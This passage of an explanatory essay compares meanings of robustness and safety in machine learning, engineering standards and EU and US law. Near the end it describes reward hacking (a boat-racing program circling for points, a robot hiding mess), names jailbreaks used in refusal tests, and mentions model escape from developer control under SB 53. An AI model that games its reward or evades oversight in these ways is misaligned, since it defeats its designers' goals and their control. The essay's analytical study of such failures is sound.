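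d(T, T_m) ≤ α for every m in the domain

where d measures the difference and α is the tolerance.

For SMIRK's pedestrian detector, for instance, the target could be the share of pedestrians found, the modifier their clothing, and the tolerance two percentage points. If the domain is dark coats and business suits, the detector may be robust. If an engineer adds reflective strips to the domain, the same detector may no longer be robust.

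| Sense | What should hold up | Against which changes | How far may it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust statistics | The quality of a test or an estimate | Data that depart from the assumed distribution | A little, for realistic departures |
| Software engineering | Correct operation | Invalid inputs and stress | Usually not at all, except in speed |
| Adversarial robustness | The right label for an image | Every change within the attacker's budget | Not at all |
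| Corruption robustness | Average accuracy | A list of blurs, noises and weather effects | Usually no fixed limit, only a ranking of models |
| Robustness to distribution shift | Accuracy on a population | Data from another place, time or device | By an amount that the user has to choose |

Corruption robustness does not quite fit the four-part relation, because it is measured as an average and the relation requires stability for every change in the domain. Average accuracy over 15 corruptions can stay high even when accuracy in fog falls sharply, so a developer who wants to claim robustness to fog needs the score for fog.

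Small differences in setting can lead researchers to test different things. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One network detected kidney cancer in images of stained tissue, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other detected tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both teams measured how well their network separated sick from healthy cases before and after the change, so the target was the same. A hospital that bought both products because each was "robust" would have evidence of how one performs under attack and how the other performs on a new population.

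The target needs the same care. A video filter for children should have high precision, meaning that nearly every video it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop using a system to detect shoplifters may care more about recall, the share of shoplifters the system catches, and accept some false alarms. If poor lighting halved the system's recall but left its precision unchanged, its maker could truthfully call its precision robust to poor lighting, even though the system would catch only half as many shoplifters. Nolte and colleagues raise the possibility of "robustness hacking", in which a developer picks the metric that makes a model look most robust.

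These questions cover the property, conditions and threshold of an assurance claim, but not its object or evidence. Some official descriptions of robustness omit even the conditions. According to Tamponi and colleagues, an existing standard on neural networks describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no real system can do.

### The distance that a proof covers

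Withstanding one attack does not prove that a model is robust. Many defences against adversarial examples looked good until somebody tried a stronger attack, so researchers looked for certified robustness, a guarantee that no change within a stated distance of an input alters the model's output. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave a guarantee that applies to networks of any size and design.

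Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f and adds random noise to every pixel value of an image x. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f gives most often to these noisy copies. Suppose f labels a share p of them "pedestrian", where p is more than one half, and an attacker then adds a change δ to the image.

To find how far the attacker can go, Cohen and colleagues work out the least favourable f that still returns "pedestrian" with probability p. This f divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and returns its other answers on the side that δ points towards. Along δ, the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A noisy copy lands on the "pedestrian" side with probability p, so the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a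 given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Moving the image towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces the probability of "pedestrian" to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half as long as the expression in the brackets is positive. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its answer for every change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Any other f with the same p does at least as well as the least favourable one, so the guarantee does not depend on how the network works inside. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because that guarantee would fail for the least favourable f.

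With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by one grey level out of 255 moves the image by

√150,528 × (1/255) = 1.52

The guarantee does not cover the brighter image, although hardly anybody could see the difference. The classifier may well label it correctly anyway. For the guarantee to cover it, R would have to exceed 1.52, which at the same noise level would require f to give the same answer on about 99.9% of the noisy copies. If all the values change by the same amount, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of only 0.42 of a grey level, which rounding would erase in an ordinary image file.

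The same length allows much larger changes if they affect only a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. The ℓ2 norm is convenient for the proof, but it does not match what people notice. A certificate for small attacks therefore cannot replace a test of robustness to changes in brightness, one of the 15 everyday corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark.

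In practice, nobody knows p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate a lower bound for it. They accepted at most a 0.1% chance of reporting a radius that was too large. This took 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Brightening an image by two grey levels moves it by 3.04, so the procedure can't certify a radius large enough to include that change at this noise level.

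More noise gives larger certified radii but less accuracy. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet images correctly, and 49% of the images had both the right label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled only 44% correctly, and 12% had both the right label and a certified radius of at least 3.

Some researchers have loosened the guarantee because it takes so much computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs only one run of the model. It is meant to keep the chance of a certification failure below a chosen level across the test inputs, rather than certify each input. That may be a reasonable trade for a developer who processes millions of images, but a reader familiar with the older kind of certificate may wrongly think that a particular image has its own guarantee.

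### Certified by whom, and for what?

An aviation authority certifies a type of aircraft by examining the maker's analyses and tests and deciding that the design of the whole machine meets published requirements. Certification of a medical device likewise concerns a product and its intended use, and for riskier devices in the EU it involves a body independent of the maker. In randomized smoothing, a program issues a certificate for one image at a time, and the developers can run that program themselves. The certificate states that the smoothed classifier g keeps the same label within radius R of the image. It does not cover the original network f or a car that contains it.

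A classifier can have that property and still be wrong. As Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the current label is wrong, the nearest different label may be the correct one. A classifier that mistakes a pyramid for a person, as SMIRK's detector did, could receive a certificate for the mistake. An image that an attacker has already altered could also receive one. Cullen and colleagues also imagine a classifier that favours the same class with a probability of 0.75 for every image. This useless classifier would receive a certificate for every input.

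Researchers who test on labelled images avoid the problem by counting only the certificates that accompany a correct answer. The 49% above was calculated this way. Images from a car's camera on the road have no labels, so a certificate issued there cannot show whether the pedestrian is real.

Cullen and colleagues list other limits. A certificate for small changes in pixel values usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the picture. A guarantee in one norm may cover very little in another, as the brightness example shows. An attacker who can see the certificates can also search for adversarial examples more efficiently by skipping the areas where the certificates rule them out. Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators show certificates only to people they trust.

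Their larger complaint is about the words "certified" and "guarantee". They believe these words lead users to expect general protection, and that an operator who relies on them may neglect other defences. They warn of "security theater". They also consider the replies that partial protection is better than none and that the research is still meant for specialists who understand the conditions. They accept that certificates can improve security, but think non-specialists will eventually read the claims too.

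Their mathematical argument is solid, but their claim about readers is a prediction. They do not report an operator who dropped other defences because of a certificate, and they call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. Cohen and colleagues state the norm, the radius and the chance of error, so the risk of confusion arises mainly when somebody shortens their result to "certified robust".

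### Errors and attacks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or university admissions, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define robustness, but *Article 15* separates it from cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience to unauthorized outsiders who exploit the system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance, and names adversarial examples as one such threat.

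Nolte and colleagues conclude that robustness in Article 15 concerns unintentional causes and cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. They say the Act's robustness corresponds to what researchers call natural or non-adversarial robustness, and its cybersecurity to adversarial robustness, though each legal term also covers other things. A supplier that offers a high score against adversarial attacks as evidence of "robustness" therefore has evidence for the cybersecurity requirement in paragraph 5, but perhaps none for the robustness requirement in paragraph 4. The certified radius in the pedestrian example would belong under cybersecurity, and a test in fog under robustness.

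The match is loose, and Nolte and colleagues offer it only as a simple explanatory model. "Errors", "faults" and backup plans are engineers' terms, not ones from research on distribution shift. A new hospital with older patients is not obviously an error, a fault or an inconsistency. However, Recital 75, in the explanatory part of the Act, also mentions unexpected situations, which makes it easier to include such a shift. Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs, a problem machine learning researchers often study under fairness. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act does not separate accidents from attacks in this way, yet a certificate under it can serve as proof of compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

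The division also affects general-purpose models, such as large language models. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires adequate cybersecurity from makers of models it classes as posing systemic risk, but they find no explicit robustness requirement for these models. A maker must protect such a model against attackers who try to get round its safety measures, but the Act does not expressly require it to cope with noisy or unfamiliar data unless it forms part of a high-risk system.

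### How attacks moved out of robustness

The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed, used "robust" much more broadly. As Hornischer notes, the guidelines called for trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. One of their more specific principles, "technical robustness and safety", also covered reliability and security. It called for systems that reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm. It included resilience to attacks but, according to Nolte and colleagues, did not mention cybersecurity.

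In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the Commission still listed resilience to attacks under "robustness and accuracy". According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first of these official documents to separate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to assign attacks to cybersecurity.

The older meaning survives in Recital 27 of the final Act, which refers to the 2019 guidelines and describes technical robustness as including resilience to attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this is probably left over from the drafting process. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight when it interprets a law. A reader could therefore correctly conclude from Recital 27 that robustness includes defence against attackers, or from Article 15 that such defence is a separate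 requirement.

### How robust is robust enough?

Article 15 also describes the required level of robustness in two ways. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level", while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". The second sounds stricter, because an engineer can nearly always add another sensor, backup or month of testing, but "as possible" also allows for what cannot be done. The European Commission's short, non-binding summary above the article omits that phrase and says only that systems should be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults.

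Nolte and colleagues resolve the conflict by treating "appropriate" as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its application. For robustness, the appropriate level is then "as resilient as possible". They soften this using other articles of the Act, which require a provider to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance its measures against one another, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For cybersecurity, paragraph 5 requires systems to be "resilient" rather than "as resilient as possible", with technical solutions that suit the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard than for robustness, perhaps because a provider has more control over its own system's faults than over attackers' actions.

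This is a sensible reading of the text, but it does not give an engineer a target. For example, SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced false positives but made the system miss more nearby pedestrians. SMIRK's makers could not have used "as resilient as possible" to decide whether to keep it. They could decide only because they had already set limits for both errors, based on the harm each could cause.

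## What do engineers and regulators mean by safety?

SMIRK's makers accepted that their system might miss up to 7% of nearby pedestrians, and they still argued that it was safe. Engineers see no contradiction in this, because some risk always remains and they call a product safe when that risk is small enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC publish Guide 51 for people who write standards. Its current edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

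### A word that standards writers distrust

Harm in Guide 51 includes damage to people, property and the environment. Designers should work out who will use the product and how, including predictable misuse, such as a child climbing on it. They then identify the hazards, estimate the risk from each and reduce it until it is tolerable. Changing the design comes first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions last, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. To protect fingers from a washing machine's spinning drum, for example, a designer should fit a door lock before considering a warning label.

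In Clause 4 of the guide, ISO/IEC say the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They advise against using "safe" or "safety" as a descriptive adjective when it adds no information, because readers are likely to take it as a promise that there is no risk. They recommend that standards name the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet" and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant" one.

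Standards writers have known about this problem for at least 36 years, although shops still sell "safety helmets". The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase from a 1986 guide, and added that "there can be no absolute safety". It already recommended "protective helmet", and called the adjective "safety" "not incorrect" but unnecessary and likely to mislead. By 2014 the advice was to avoid the adjective.

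The 2014 edition has a small inconsistency that matters for new technology. Clause 4 describes "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, but the formal definition has no such limit. A product with a serious hazard that nobody has noticed is therefore safe under clause 4 but may well be unsafe under the definition.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

ISO/IEC defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The level also depends on cost and technical feasibility, and it needs review when cheaper or better protection becomes available. The 1990 edition called estimating the likelihood and severity of harm an "empirical scientific activity" and distinguished it from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which depended on the society concerned.

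Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter for engineering students in Norway, lists authorities, companies and society as those who judge safety in practice, depending on the sector. English law requires operators to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Ladkin (2008) reports that the British safety regulator used IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system had met that requirement.

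Some safety thresholds are numerical. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year for every 10,000 people, with a design target of one for every 100 million. In a city of a million people, the limit equals 100 deaths a year and the target equals one death a century. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, use his work to criticize AI developers, arguing that no such body has set thresholds for AI and that AI companies have set their own instead.

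Khlaaf and Myers West's history fits nuclear power better than engineering in general. Lundteigen notes that companies set acceptance criteria in some industries, and ISO/IEC let manufacturers assess the risk of hazards they identify themselves. However, those companies usually work under a regulator that can reject their criteria, and Khlaaf and Myers West find no such regulator for AI. They also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. That is a good reason not to rely on the average alone, but the comparison is still relevant. ISO/IEC allow designers to evaluate a risk by comparison with similar products, and a city deciding whether to admit driverless taxis will want to know how often human taxi drivers crash.

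### An aircraft that worked as specified

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. An A320 slows down with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift) and thrust reversers on its engines. Spoilers or reversers that opened fully in the air could make the aircraft crash, so its designers prevented them from doing so until there was evidence that it had landed. The reversers required weight on both main landing gear legs. The spoilers required either at least 6,300 kg on each leg or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides.

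The pilots had banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched the runway 770 metres from its start, and the left leg followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed shut, and the crew could not override the lock. The wheel brakes took hold about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the end of the wet runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Two of the 70 people on board died and 51 were seriously injured.

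The official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) republished online, found that the aircraft was serviceable. It criticizes the crew at length for flying about 20 knots faster than usual because of a wind warning, switching off the weather radar, not acting on a display that showed too much tailwind, and trying to brake when they should have taken off again. Three of the main tyres were badly worn. The braking logic was therefore only one of several contributing factors, and it did not fail in the engineer's sense of the word, because the spoilers performed as specified.

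### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls this kind of event a component interaction accident. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999 even though its legs and its software both met their requirements. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software's designers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut off the engines and the craft crashed.

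Leveson argues that a reliable component can be unsafe, because engineers judge failure, and therefore reliability, against the component's requirements. If those requirements are dangerous in some situation, a perfectly reliable component will do the dangerous thing every time that situation arises. The same is true of whole systems, such as a chemical plant that produces chemicals very reliably while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. In a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, she gives the example of a gun that harms nobody when fired in an empty desert but could kill someone in a crowded shopping mall, though it is equally reliable in both places.

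The opposite case is common on railways. In a traditional signalling circuit, a weak current runs through the rails, and a train's wheels divert it, which turns the signal behind the train red. A broken wire or a flat battery also interrupts the current and turns the signal red. On a line with bad wiring this might happen every week. Trains stop and passengers arrive late, but nobody gets hurt. Leveson calls such a design fail-safe, because it fails into a safe state. This only works if a safe state exists, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop the way a train can.

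Engineers sometimes have to give up some reliability to get more safety, or the reverse. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and may do more damage. Leveson concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

One example in each direction is enough to prove that conclusion, and she has several. She goes further in the column, writing that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years and that none happened because code failed to implement requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because after almost any accident an investigator can think of a requirement that would have prevented it and then call the original list incomplete. She also concedes an exception to her rule about reliability, for systems whose only goal is safety. Engineers build many such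 systems, and IEC 61508 is about them.

### Functional safety and its four levels

The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on the safety-related system working correctly. A sensor and valve that shut off the gas when pressure rises too high provide functional safety. A thick wall between the gas tank and the control room also protects people, but it is passive, so it belongs to another part of safety engineering.

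IEC 61508 grades each safety function with a safety integrity level, or SIL. The grade depends on how much the function has to reduce a risk, and each grade comes with a permitted range of dangerous failures. Functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average have a limit for each occasion. Functions that it needs more often, or all the time, have a limit per hour. Lundteigen gives these ranges:

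| Level | Chance of failure each time the plant needs the function | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose the gas pressure rises dangerously once a year, and the shut-off function fails 0.5% of the time, which puts it in SIL 2. A dangerous rise then goes unchecked about once in 200 years. If the owners think that is too often, they need a better shut-off or a second kind of protection.

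In their paper on AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues cite SIL 4 as an example of how engineers limit harm, and state that it requires a dangerous failure probability of less than 10⁻⁵. The standard sets the limit at 10⁻⁴ for each occasion when the safety function is needed, so their figure, which is the bottom of the SIL 4 range, is ten times too strict. They give no unit, and a reader who took the figure as an hourly rate would have a limit 1,000 times too lenient. The hourly limit is 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4 and 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1. None of their measurements depend on the figure, but an AI developer who copied it into a specification could end up with a target for the wrong level.

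A higher SIL also means stricter rules for hardware, software, testing and staff competence, partly because failure probabilities leave out many design mistakes. A SIL applies to one safety function, not the whole plant. A factory with a SIL 4 function may be more dangerous than a factory without one, since engineers ask for SIL 4 only where the risk is very high. Lundteigen adds that some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railway signalling often depends on it.

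### Why cars needed a second standard

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. When ISO published the standard in 2011, this definition covered most of what worried car engineers, such as an airbag firing on the motorway because of a short circuit.

Driver assistance systems can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions. For example, the software may fail to detect a cyclist when low sun shines into the camera, even though the lens is clean, the chip is sound and the program runs as written. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover such cases. ISO addressed them in a provisional document in 2019 and a full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. The standard covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable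 risk from *functional insufficiencies*.

An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. SMIRK had both kinds. Its performance was insufficient when it mistook pyramids for people, and its specification was insufficient because SMIRK could meet its main requirement and still hit a running pedestrian. ISO 21448 would also have covered the Warsaw braking logic if it had been in a car. Developers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn an insufficiency into a hazard. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and try to find as many of the unknown hazardous ones as they can. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver reading her phone because the car seems to steer well on its own.

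ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older standards to parts of a vehicle that use AI, and covers the risk from outputs that are not good enough as well as from systematic errors and hardware faults. Its main addition is guidance on things that a conventional program does not have, such as training data. Developers specify what the data must contain, check it against that specification and maintain it over the vehicle's life. If a detector's training data had no images of people in reflective clothing, that would be a defect that someone was responsible for finding. Developers also have to argue from evidence that the trained part is safe enough, and monitor it after the cars are on the road. The document sets no error rate that every network must meet,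 so the people who build and approve the car have to decide what is tolerable.

### What counts as safety in law

The EU's AI Act does not define safety, but it does define a "safety component". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable, lists being a safety component as one of the two ways an AI system becomes high-risk. In the Act as adopted in 2024, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, a term the Act did not explain, or if its failure or malfunction endangered people's health and safety or property.

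The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did change this. It keeps both parts of the definition and adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as determined by the system's provider, is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or user assistance, but Article 6(1b) still covers any AI system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the narrower rules apply from 2 August 2028.

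In a lift, software that detects a hand between the closing doors has a safety function, which makes it a safety component. Software that decides on which floor the empty lift should wait serves only efficiency and doesn't qualify. If a third program smooths the ride for comfort, but a fault in it could throw passengers to the floor, it is a safety component under Article 6(1b), whatever its maker intended. The test is what would happen if the component failed, so a component can qualify even if the accident that eventually occurs involves no failure. The Act lists fundamental rights alongside health and safety, so a biased recruitment tool can be high-risk without being a safety component.

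Under US law, whether a medical device counts as safe depends on its benefits as well as its risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness" before a maker may sell a device in the riskiest class. Under the agency's regulations, a device meets the safety requirement when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended use and with adequate directions and warnings. Effectiveness means that the device will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is for. A heart pump that sometimes causes strokes can pass the safety test for patients who would otherwise die, but could fail it for patients with a mild condition. Software that looks for tumours in scans can harm patients mainly by giving wrong answers, so evidence of its accuracy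 bears on both safety and effectiveness. Most AI devices reach the US market by another route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers of the most powerful AI models and concerns much larger harm. Its central term is "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

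New York's RAISE Act, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, is similar. The version the legislature passed in June defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to amend it to be closer to California's law. Both laws leave out some harm that ISO/IEC would include. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people in separate conversations, it would be unsafe by the definition in Guide 51, but it would probably not pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Readers therefore learn very little about such advice from a developer's report that it has met its safety obligations in California.

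### Accidents and attackers

SB 53 counts unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) as a "critical safety incident" if it leads to death or injury. Most engineers would call this a security problem. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) propose distinguishing safety from security by intent. Under their definitions, an AI system is safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

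They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the two agree. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. An engineer who has tested only the checksum against noise therefore doesn't know whether the message is protected from deliberate changes.

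Functional safety engineers make a similar distinction. The third edition of IEC 61508, which the 61508 Association expects in early 2027, requires developers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards. According to the scope published by the IEC (2026), it sets no other requirements for such acts and refers readers to separate security standards. The IEC also lists a clarification about artificial intelligence among the changes to the first part of the standard.

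The line between safety and security is harder to draw for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot gives a user instructions for making a poison. The user intends harm but the developer does not, and nobody has stolen, altered or disabled the system, so this is not obviously an attack on it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misuse is difficult to classify, and they trace how "AI safety" came to include it. Early work aimed to keep powerful future systems beneficial. An influential 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was about accidents and treated security as a related but separate field. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* counted preventing malicious use as part of safety. The meaning of "misuse" has shifted too. In Guide 51 it means predictable human behaviour, like standing on a chair to change a light bulb, while in the AI report it includes cyberattacks and disinformation.

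Some languages have one word for both safety and security. The Chinese *anquan* appears in the names of both China's Work Safety Law and its Cybersecurity Law. The official English title of a 2024 Chinese framework is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, although a technical committee on cybersecurity issued it and it covers attacks and criminal use as well as defects in models. Translators into English have to choose between the two words even when the Chinese text doesn't distinguish the meanings. The German *Sicherheit* also has both meanings, so German engineers use longer terms, such as *funktionale Sicherheit* for functional safety and *Informationssicherheit* for information security, or borrow the English words.

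Governments that have separate words for safety and security also switch between them. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been its focus from the start. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the job of evaluating risks to cybersecurity and from biological and chemical weapons. An institute can keep working on safety after dropping the word from its name. In July 2025 the British institute launched a fund for research on alignment, which is about AI systems that do harm without any attacker, and which Lin and colleagues classify as safety.

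## What do machine learning researchers mean by safety?

Machine learning researchers often study a model's safety before anyone has decided what the model will be used for. Over the past decade they have used "safety" in at least six senses, each with its own measurements.

### Risk, and ignorance of the risk

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety much as engineers do, as reducing both the risk of harmful events and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remove. An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold, so recommending a dull film is not a safety problem.

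Developers usually train a model h by minimizing its average error on m training examples:

average error = (1/m) × (sum of L(h(x), y) over the m examples)

Here L measures how far the model's answer h(x) is from the right answer y. Varshney points out several ways a model with a low average L can still be dangerous. The examples may come from the wrong population, or include nobody with a rare condition. L usually measures the size of a mistake rather than the harm to the patient. The average is also a reliable guide only over many cases. If a diagnostic model errs on 1% of patients, a clinic has an 18% chance of at least one mistake among its first 20 patients.

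To allow for uncertainty, Varshney borrows the engineer's safety margin. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the model's error under them, and R*(θ) for the lowest error that any model could achieve there. The developer chooses the h that minimizes the largest shortfall:

max over θ of ( R(h, θ) − R*(θ) )

Suppose a model may be used at either of two hospitals, where the lowest achievable error rates are 1% and 5%. Model A has error rates of 1% and 12%, and Model B has 4% and 6%. The largest gap between a model's error rate and the lowest achievable rate is seven percentage points for A and three for B, so B has the better safety margin. A developer with data from only the first hospital would choose A.

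Varshney thought safety mattered greatly in medical diagnosis, lending and prison sentencing, but much less in choosing a website's top news story. Researchers who study misinformation might disagree about the news story. They couldn't settle the disagreement with mathematics, because someone first has to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as harm.

### Badly specified goals

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes the field's subject as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may result from poor design, a description Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *What Is AI Safety?* One of the 2016 paper's examples is a cleaning robot. If its reward depends on how little mess it sees, the robot may learn to cover the mess up. If its reward doesn't mention vases, it may knock one over to cross the room faster.

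OpenAI soon found a real case in a boat-racing game. Its researchers rewarded a program for points, expecting it to finish the race to get them. Instead, the program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its boat crashed into others, caught fire and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

Researchers who use "safety" in this sense measure the gap between a system's score and the result its designer wanted. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 would call the boat's problem an insufficient specification, because the program did what it was rewarded for. The Mars Polar Lander's software shut off the engines for a similar reason.

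### Costs with a limit

Reinforcement learning is the method that trained the boat, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Many researchers in this area call a program safe if it satisfies a constraint. They assign a cost c to each undesirable event, in addition to the reward r, and solve

maximize E[ r₁ + r₂ + … ] subject to E[ c₁ + c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is the permitted cost. They report the average cost per run and often the number of violations during training, because a robot that learns by trial and error may hit many things before it learns to avoid them.

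The limit applies to an average. Suppose a delivery robot may average at most 0.1 collisions per trip. A robot that has one collision every ten trips meets the limit, and so does one that makes 99 trips without a collision and then has ten on the hundredth. Some researchers therefore impose hard constraints, which the program may never violate.

This sense of safety resembles a safety integrity level, since both set a limit on dangerous events. However, an engineer derives the limit from the harm a failure could cause in a particular plant, while a researcher can choose c and d to make a useful test problem. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found that most studies of safe reinforcement learning test their methods in simulation.

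### Robustness as a branch of safety

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a research agenda for machine learning safety in 2021. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the agenda's four problems as robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which concerns the wider setting in which people use a model. Under this scheme, a paper on foggy images or adversarial examples counts as safety research, and its measure of safety is accuracy on altered data.

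Mohseni and colleagues distinguish safety, which they treat as a property of a whole system, from "dependability", a model's ability to keep its prediction errors low. They complain that machine learning papers often use "safety" loosely to mean dependability against attackers. Although their survey's title refers to safety, they explain that it covers the dependability of models rather than the safety of complex systems, so a reader who skipped the section on terminology could easily misunderstand its scope.

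### Refusing harmful requests

For language models, safety often means refusing harmful requests. A tester asks the model for things like bomb instructions or malicious code and reports the share of requests it refuses, or the share of attempts that succeed. Some tests add jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass the model's training. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so researchers also check whether it answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

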